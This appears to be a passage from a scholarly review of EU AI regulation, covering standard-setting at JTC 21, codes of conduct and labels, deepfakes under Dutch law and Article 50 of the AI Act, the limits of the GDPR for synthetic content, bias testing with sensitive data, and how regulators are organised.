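Both points apply to standards in general. Kamara discusses the AI Act when considering who takes part in writing standards, using Ombudsman case 1974/2025/MIK as an example. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients and open up the minutes and working documents. In reply to a separate request, the Commission said it had no documents showing the affiliations.

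The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how it could do so.

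This decision concerns the Commission's conduct and does not settle whether large companies dominate JTC 21. The committee surveyed its members and observers in spring 2025. Of the 195 eligible people, 146 responded, but according to the newsletter, they may not be representative. Outsiders can't check the complaint because there is no public list of affiliations.

A reform of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU law on standardisation, could change some of this. The Commission was consulting on it until December 2025. Kamara listed several of the options:

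- voting rights for small companies, consumers and other societal groups
- a minimum share of participants from particular groups
- free publication of the parts of standards that matter legally
- faster adoption of international standards

The last option conflicts with Kamara's warning that international standards do not fully match EU law, and none of the four would make standards bodies liable. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, wants a further limit. Its *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* insists that standards must not regulate workers' rights or working conditions. This limit would be hard to apply to software that ranks applicants or assigns shifts, because technical choices in such software can also determine how workers are treated.

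### A label for lower-risk systems

Harmonised standards for high-risk AI do not protect people affected by other systems. Stuurman and Lachaud (2022), in *Regulating AI. A label to complete the proposed Act on Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the 2021 draft concentrated on banned and high-risk uses and left a wide range of other systems with hardly any AI-specific rules, although some could seriously affect fundamental rights. They considered options for a voluntary label to improve protection against the risks of medium- and low-risk systems.

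For example, Annex III covers software that private landlords use to rank prospective tenants only if it assesses creditworthiness. Other tenant-ranking software is still subject to data protection and discrimination law, but its provider does not have to meet the Act's requirements on data quality, testing or human oversight. A label could show landlords which products meet such requirements anyway.

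A label's credibility depends on who checks it. If providers award it to themselves, it proves little. Independent testing would make it more credible, but small providers might not be able to afford the testing. Under either arrangement, providers of the worst products have the least reason to seek a label. A label also informs the buyer, who in this case is the landlord, while the tenant bears the harm and has no say in which software the landlord uses.

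The final Act relies on voluntary codes of conduct instead. Under Article 95, the AI Office and member states encourage providers of systems that are not high-risk to adopt some or all of the high-risk requirements. Individual providers, deployers or their associations can write the codes, which need clear objectives and indicators. But the article creates no common label and requires no independent check, so a tenant could not easily tell whether the landlord's software follows a code. Kutscher writes that the codes' influence remains to be seen.

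A label could also cover more systems than in 2022, because Article 6 now lets providers exempt some systems in high-risk areas.

### Kutscher on who will hold power

Kutscher starts from the idea of a "regulatory space", which the scholars Leigh Hancher and Michael Moran developed in the 1980s. On this view, a new law enters a field where companies, authorities and other groups already have influence. That influence comes from legal powers as well as expertise, staff and money. Kutscher first identifies who has which powers over high-risk systems under the Act, leaving out general-purpose models, and then takes these other resources into account.

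Kutscher expects the Commission to hold much of the rule-making power. It issues guidelines on what counts as AI, appoints members of the Act's advisory bodies and can amend several annexes. Later events have strengthened this prediction. The Commission has decided to assess the AI standards with its own staff, and the 2026 amendments put its AI Office in sole charge of most systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model. That change also weakens Kutscher's forecast that national market surveillance authorities would do most of the enforcement.

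Kutscher also calls CEN and CENELEC "quasi-rule-makers" and expects large technology companies to have an advantage in their committees, because they know the technology best and can pay for experts to attend. However, national members can stop a draft, as the failed vote on quality management showed, and the Commission can still reject a finished one. So far, the standards bodies have had more effect through their timetable than through the content of their standards, which Kutscher focused on. Their late standards helped to delay the rules for recruitment software by 16 months.

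The forecast of uneven enforcement looks sound. Kutscher pointed out that some countries had given their data protection authorities far fewer resources than others, and suggested the same could happen under the AI Act. Member states were slow to set up the Act's authorities. It is too early to tell whether people will prefer complaining to these authorities over going to court, because the right to complain has applied only since August 2026.

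Kutscher hoped that equality bodies and other fundamental rights bodies would cooperate with market surveillance authorities, because the Act gave the rights bodies access to providers' documents. Under the 2026 amendments, they get these documents through the market surveillance authorities. This guarantees some contact but makes the rights bodies depend on an authority that may be short of staff.

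To counter the power of industry, Kutscher proposes public funding so that civil society groups and research institutes can assess products as notified bodies. Otherwise, she expects only a small number of consultancy firms to qualify. But the proposal would not affect most of the uses in Annex III, because providers assess those systems themselves. Funding these groups to take part in JTC 21 would probably help job applicants more, since the committee's standards will shape how every provider of recruitment software tests its product.

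### Bassini's "high-stakes experiment"

Bassini (2025) is concerned more with whether the Act can work than with who holds power. *Regulate to Compete?*, an essay for the think tank CERRE, describes the Act as a test of the EU's wish to regulate technology according to its values. The EU is attempting this without leading in the technology, while the United States and China compete for that lead. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU, and it requires developers of general-purpose models to respect EU copyright rules even if they train the models elsewhere.

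Bassini is concerned with how the EU should regulate, and does not conclude that it should regulate less. He sees the main danger as compliance becoming a box-ticking exercise. He cites scholars who fear that the Act will promise to protect rights but fail to do so. Other countries would then have little reason to copy it, and the EU would risk isolation instead of setting a global standard.

Bassini's main example is the duty to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights. The assessment covers every right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, with no indication of which ones matter for a given system, and companies usually lack human rights expertise. Many will also struggle to tell whether their system is high-risk. He adds that the Commission's guidelines on other parts of the Act have not always reduced uncertainty and have made the rules more complex.

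The problem is real but narrower than the essay suggests, because Article 27 exempts most private employers, including most buyers of recruitment software. For the organisations it does cover, Denmark's human rights institute and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law published a guide to these assessments in December 2025, according to the ETUC newsletter. The guide recommends involving the people affected, judging how severe and likely each harm is, and making the process public. But it is not binding, and the AI Office's official questionnaire may have more influence on what organisations do.

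The postponement of the high-risk rules fits Bassini's remark that the EU's approach faced growing political and economic pressure, although the official reasons were practical. Whether the EU is isolated is harder to assess, because no provider has had to comply with the high-risk rules yet, so other countries cannot learn from the EU's experience with them.

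## Studies of generative AI and data protection

Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or video and, unlike recruitment software, has no set purpose. The same program can put an actor into a film scene or a colleague into a pornographic video. Tilburg researchers first studied this problem through deepfakes, then asked more broadly whether the law should deal with harmful uses after they occur or restrict the technology before it spreads.

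### Deepfakes under Dutch law

WODC, a research institute linked to the Dutch justice ministry, commissioned a study of deepfakes from TILT, according to Tilburg University's *Deepfakes may in time disrupt society*. The main question was whether Dutch law had to change to deal with unlawful deepfakes. Van der Sloot, Wagensveld and Koops (2021), in *Deepfakes*, focused on fakes that citizens make of other citizens. They reviewed the literature, analysed Dutch and European law and interviewed 15 experts, four of them specialists in Dutch court procedure. They also scanned foreign laws and obtained detailed accounts of the laws in China and the United States. The study was exploratory, so it covers many areas of law without going deeply into each.

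TILT researchers found that Dutch criminal law could deal with most deepfakes serious enough to deserve punishment, including sexual videos that people share. But it did not cover a man who used an app to turn a colleague's holiday photos from social media into a pornographic video only for himself. The researchers left it to politicians to decide whether it should. They also found a gap in the law on identity fraud. One article covered the misuse of biometric data for identification and another covered only non-biometric data, so neither covered misusing someone's face for other purposes.

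If the man posts the video publicly, the GDPR also applies. He needs a lawful ground, such as her consent or an interest that outweighs hers. A harmless satire of a politician might meet this test, but the pornographic video would not. He must also tell her that she appears in the video. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so the researchers asked whether it prohibits deepfakes altogether.

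TILT researchers concluded that most harmful uses were already illegal or restricted, and that the main problem was enforcement. Victims usually have to start a civil case themselves, and internet companies do not always help identify the maker.

The study lists 12 options for lawmakers without choosing between them. Some are modest, such as closing the gap on identity fraud, protecting the dead from unwanted imitation or running a public information campaign. Two would change much more. One would ban people from making, offering, downloading or using deepfake technology. The other would require internet providers, citizens or the data protection authority to check before publication whether content is authentic and lawful.

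### Two figures and their dates

The case for strong measures relies partly on the estimate that more than 95% of deepfakes are non-consensual pornography. Van der Sloot and colleagues took it from *The State of Deepfakes*, a 2019 report by the company Sensity, which they say found that 96% of deepfake videos were of this kind. Their summary applies the estimate to all deepfakes, which they define to include photos and sound. The figure appears again in *Regulating the Synthetic Society* (van der Sloot, 2024), a book on generative AI, humanoid robots, and virtual and augmented reality. Because the figure describes online video in 2019, it cannot show how people use the technology today.

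The experts interviewed for the 2021 study also predicted that more than 90% of digital content would be manipulated to some degree within about six years. The 2024 book gives the same share for five years ahead, which moves the date from about 2027 to 2029. The prediction counts slight changes such as automatic skin smoothing, so it could come true without much more deception.

The study's evidence on detection matters more for the law. The interviewees estimated that the best tools found only about 65% of deepfakes. Someone can also add traces of manipulation to a genuine video so that a detector labels it fake. In a British custody case, a mother submitted a fake recording of the father threatening her. Forensic examination exposed it, but checking all evidence this way would make court cases slower and more expensive.

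### From the draft label to Article 50

The 2021 draft required anyone who made deepfakes with AI to disclose that the content was artificial, but did not ban deepfakes. It made exceptions for law enforcement and for freedom of expression, art and science. Van der Sloot and colleagues objected that the draft did not explain who should receive this information or in what form. If "labelling" meant adding metadata, the hidden information attached to a file, platforms could easily find and block deepfakes, but viewers would not see the label.

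They also asked whether the duty would cover a picture of the sun with a smiling face. This objection is weaker, because the draft applied only to content that would falsely appear authentic. The book adds that a viewer's detection program would count as high-risk, but the draft put only detection by law enforcement in that category, and the final Act removed it from the list.

Article 50 of the 2024 Act settles most of these questions by dividing the duties between providers and deployers. The provider of a generative system must mark its output in a machine-detectable form, unless the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change the material. A deployer who publishes a deepfake must clearly disclose that it is artificial by the time a person first sees or hears it. If the work is evidently artistic or satirical, the disclosure must not spoil it. Article 50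 also provides for voluntary codes of practice on the details. A draft code from December 2025 proposed a common icon for viewers and a combination of metadata and invisible watermarks, which would help if someone removed the metadata.

These rules still leave out much of what the 2021 study was about. The Act does not treat people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the man who sends the fake video to a few friends has no duty to label it. The GDPR has a similar exception for household activities, which may cover sharing within a very small group. Other laws may still prohibit what he did. A label would hardly help his colleague, because viewers may humiliate her even if they know the video is fake.

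The new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material addresses her problem more directly, because it covers the tool as well as its misuse. In this one area, the EU has moved from requiring disclosure towards the kind of ban that the Tilburg researchers discussed.

### Where the GDPR stops

The GDPR protects living people whom someone can identify, directly or indirectly. Van der Sloot shows that this boundary becomes hard to draw for synthetic content:

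| Content | Does the GDPR apply? |
|---|---|
| Fake video of a living person | Yes, unless an exception applies, such as household use |
| Fake video of a dead person | Usually not, but it may if the video reveals something about a living relative |
| Fake video about a company | Usually not, but it may if one person runs the company |
| Face merged from 20 or more people | Usually not, unless someone remains recognisable |
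| Face of a person who does not exist | In principle, no |

In the last case, someone who receives a photo may not know whether the person in it exists, so they might ignore the GDPR in good faith and still violate it.

The GDPR's accuracy requirement is also difficult to apply to synthetic content, which is inaccurate by design. The regulation has no exception for trivial errors. In van der Sloot's example, a blog that gets Angela Merkel's eye colour wrong could in theory lead to a penalty. Authorities are unlikely to pursue such cases, but nobody has explained at what point a flattering filter or a politician's speech translated in a cloned voice would breach the requirement.

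The conflict is larger for the data that developers use to train models. Under the GDPR, organisations must collect personal data for a specific purpose, keep no more than they need and delete it afterwards. AI developers often gather as much data as possible and look for new uses later. Van der Sloot sees three choices for the EU: enforce the rules and prohibit much AI development, relax them and give up important protections, or keep them but ignore violations.

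These choices are too stark. The GDPR already lets organisations process some personal data without consent if their legitimate interests outweigh those of the people concerned. A regulator could accept training on this basis in some cases and prohibit it in others, such as when a developer collects intimate photos. But his warning about the third choice is serious, because a case-by-case rule protects people only if someone examines the cases.

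### Procedures instead of limits

Van der Sloot makes a related criticism, that the draft AI Act contained many procedures, such as risk assessments and record-keeping, but few limits on what a system may do. He accepts that managers take procedures seriously when fines are high, and that a regulator can easily establish that a company has not carried out an assessment. But companies make the first judgment of risk themselves, and he expects responsible ones to be too cautious and irresponsible ones to look for loopholes.

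He also doubts that impact assessments stop bad projects. Under both the GDPR and the AI Act, an organisation should abandon a project if it cannot reduce the risks enough. He writes that this seldom happens in practice and that extra safeguards make a fundamentally objectionable use look acceptable. The 2022 parliamentary study made the same objection to grading emotion recognition by risk.

As one alternative, he suggests legal limits on error rates for each sector. A diagnostic system should miss well under 1% of sick patients, and perhaps under 0.1%. A fraud detection system could miss more cases but should very rarely accuse an innocent person, because a false accusation can ruin someone's life.

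Such limits would be clear, but one percentage per sector would not be enough. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 benefit claimants commit fraud. A system that wrongly flags 1% of the honest claimants accuses 990 people. If it also catches 80% of the fraudsters, it correctly flags 800, so more than half of those flagged are innocent. A useful limit would have to account for how common fraud is and what happens to people after the system flags them. The final Act sets no such limits, but it requires providers of high-risk systems to state the level of accuracy in the instructions.

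### Checks before a technology spreads

The law can intervene when a company develops, imports or sells a technology, when someone plans to use it or to publish the result, or only afterwards. In the book, Van der Sloot argues more broadly that European law relies too heavily on the last stage. By then the colleague in the fake video has already suffered the harm. She may have to pay for a court case, and victims of revenge porn often receive only a few hundred euros.

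Rules at the earlier stages would also be easier to enforce, because there are fewer developers than users. A court judging one video considers the person in it, but not how thousands of such videos affect the position of women or people's trust in recordings. Van der Sloot therefore wants lawmakers to consider more rules and bans at those stages.

He also sets out the main objection to a ban, which is that outlawing a technology people abuse in 99% of cases would block the other 1%, along with good uses that nobody has discovered yet. The 2021 study gives examples of uses that might be lost, such as letting people with the muscle-wasting disease ALS keep speaking in their own voice and letting researchers share videos of Parkinson's patients without showing their real faces. A ban would also be hard to enforce, since people can download software from abroad. Authorities lack the staff to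 check content before publication, and companies would probably use algorithms that judge difficult legal questions too crudely.

Van der Sloot replies that a ban can work without stopping every violation. European restrictions on firearms do not remove every illegal gun, but they greatly reduce the number of people who have one. This answers the point about enforcement but not the one about lawful uses, which Van der Sloot and colleagues answered better in 2021. They found that most beneficial uses were professional, such as in medicine, film and retail, and that satire was the only common beneficial use between private citizens. A ban on consumer use could therefore preserve most of the benefits.

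It would still restrict satire, which freedom of expression protects, and it would be harder to apply now than in 2021 because general-purpose image software can do what once required a specialised deepfake app. Banning systems that produce one particular kind of harmful content, as the EU has done for intimate images, avoids much of this problem. But this works only for content that is almost never legitimate, whereas a fake speech by a politician may be fraud, satire or an authorised translation.

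Van der Sloot goes further and suggests that lawmakers seriously consider the precautionary principle, which EU treaties apply to environmental policy. In the version he quotes, an action that might harm the public should not go ahead while scientists still disagree about the danger. He acknowledges this could slow innovation at first, but thinks clear, strict rules may encourage it in the long run.

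Taken literally, this version would block almost any new technology, because someone can nearly always describe a possible harm. It would also ignore the harm of doing without a useful technology. Another of his proposals is easier to defend. An organisation that wants to use an unproven system would first measure the existing situation, then set targets, and stop using the system if it missed them by a fixed date. This allows experiments but makes the organisation show that the system works. It would suit systems used by a hospital or a benefits office better than an app anyone can download.

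### General-purpose models

The book discusses the draft Act, so its criticisms do not address the final rules for general-purpose models. Van der Sloot noted that popular AI programs had begun to refuse some harmful requests, whereas traditional software such as Microsoft Word or Paint lets people create what they like. He saw these refusals as an early check but doubted that companies would keep them, because many users found them too restrictive.

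The 2024 Act requires some of this early checking for models with systemic risk, and their providers must also report serious incidents. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole, which partly meets his objection that the law addresses only individual cases. However, a small image model adapted to make fake pornography would usually fall outside these duties.

Providers of general-purpose models must generally also publish a summary of their training data. The summary may help people discover that a developer used a particular website, but whether the developer was allowed to use the personal data on it depends on the GDPR.

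### Using sensitive data to find bias

The AI Act and the GDPR interact most directly when a company wants to check an AI system for discrimination. For example, recruitment software might shortlist 20% of applicants overall but only 10% of those from an ethnic minority. Detecting this difference requires knowing or estimating the applicants' ethnicity. But the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnicity, health, religion and other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. Consent is a doubtful solution because applicants may fear that they will not get the job if they refuse.

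Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act created the exception for detecting and correcting bias. Providers of high-risk systems could use it only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They had to restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, record why they needed it and delete it once they had corrected the bias. The rest of the GDPR still applied, so the company also needed a lawful ground for processing the data and had to inform the applicants.

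The exception had a practical weakness because it covered only the provider, which is the software company, while the employer usually holds the applicants' data. Now that deployers may use it too, an employer can test the software on its own applicants. More organisations may therefore handle sensitive data, and some will have less experience of protecting it.

A deeper problem, Van der Sloot points out, is that rules like this assume data are either sensitive or not, when organisations can turn one kind into the other. An employer that has never asked about ethnicity might estimate it from names and postcodes. The estimate is useful for finding bias but could also be used to discriminate. He asks whether the law should treat all data as personal, and worries that this might hold back innovation. Treating all data as personal would not settle the employer's case, because the employer's purpose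 matters more than the category of data.

He also criticises the EU for giving the same organisation different roles in different laws. In this example, the employer is a deployer under the AI Act and normally a controller under the GDPR, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. The employer may have to explain the same test to two authorities.

### Who should supervise

Lopez Solano and colleagues warned in 2022 that adding AI to the existing system of data oversight, which they called "centralised but overburdened", would overload it further. They proposed local and sectoral bodies to supplement the central authorities, not replace them. They also argued that lawyers in a central office may not recognise new harms without direct contact with the people affected.

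Van der Sloot agrees that regulators are overstretched but puts more emphasis on strengthening them. He wants larger budgets for existing authorities and discusses a new public body that would examine the combined effects of many AI systems. The two approaches are compatible, since a trade union could notice that several employers' software rejects older applicants but would still need an authority with the power to inspect the software.

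The choice of early checks also affects regulators' workload. Banning a harmful tool could spare them thousands of separate cases. The 2021 study suggested that the data protection authority might check content before publication, which would greatly increase its workload.

The final Act lets member states choose their market surveillance authorities, but for most high-risk uses in policing, migration and the courts they must appoint the data protection authority or a body that meets similar conditions of independence. This keeps police and migration authorities from supervising themselves. It also gives some of the most difficult cases to authorities that, according to the Tilburg researchers, already have too much to do.
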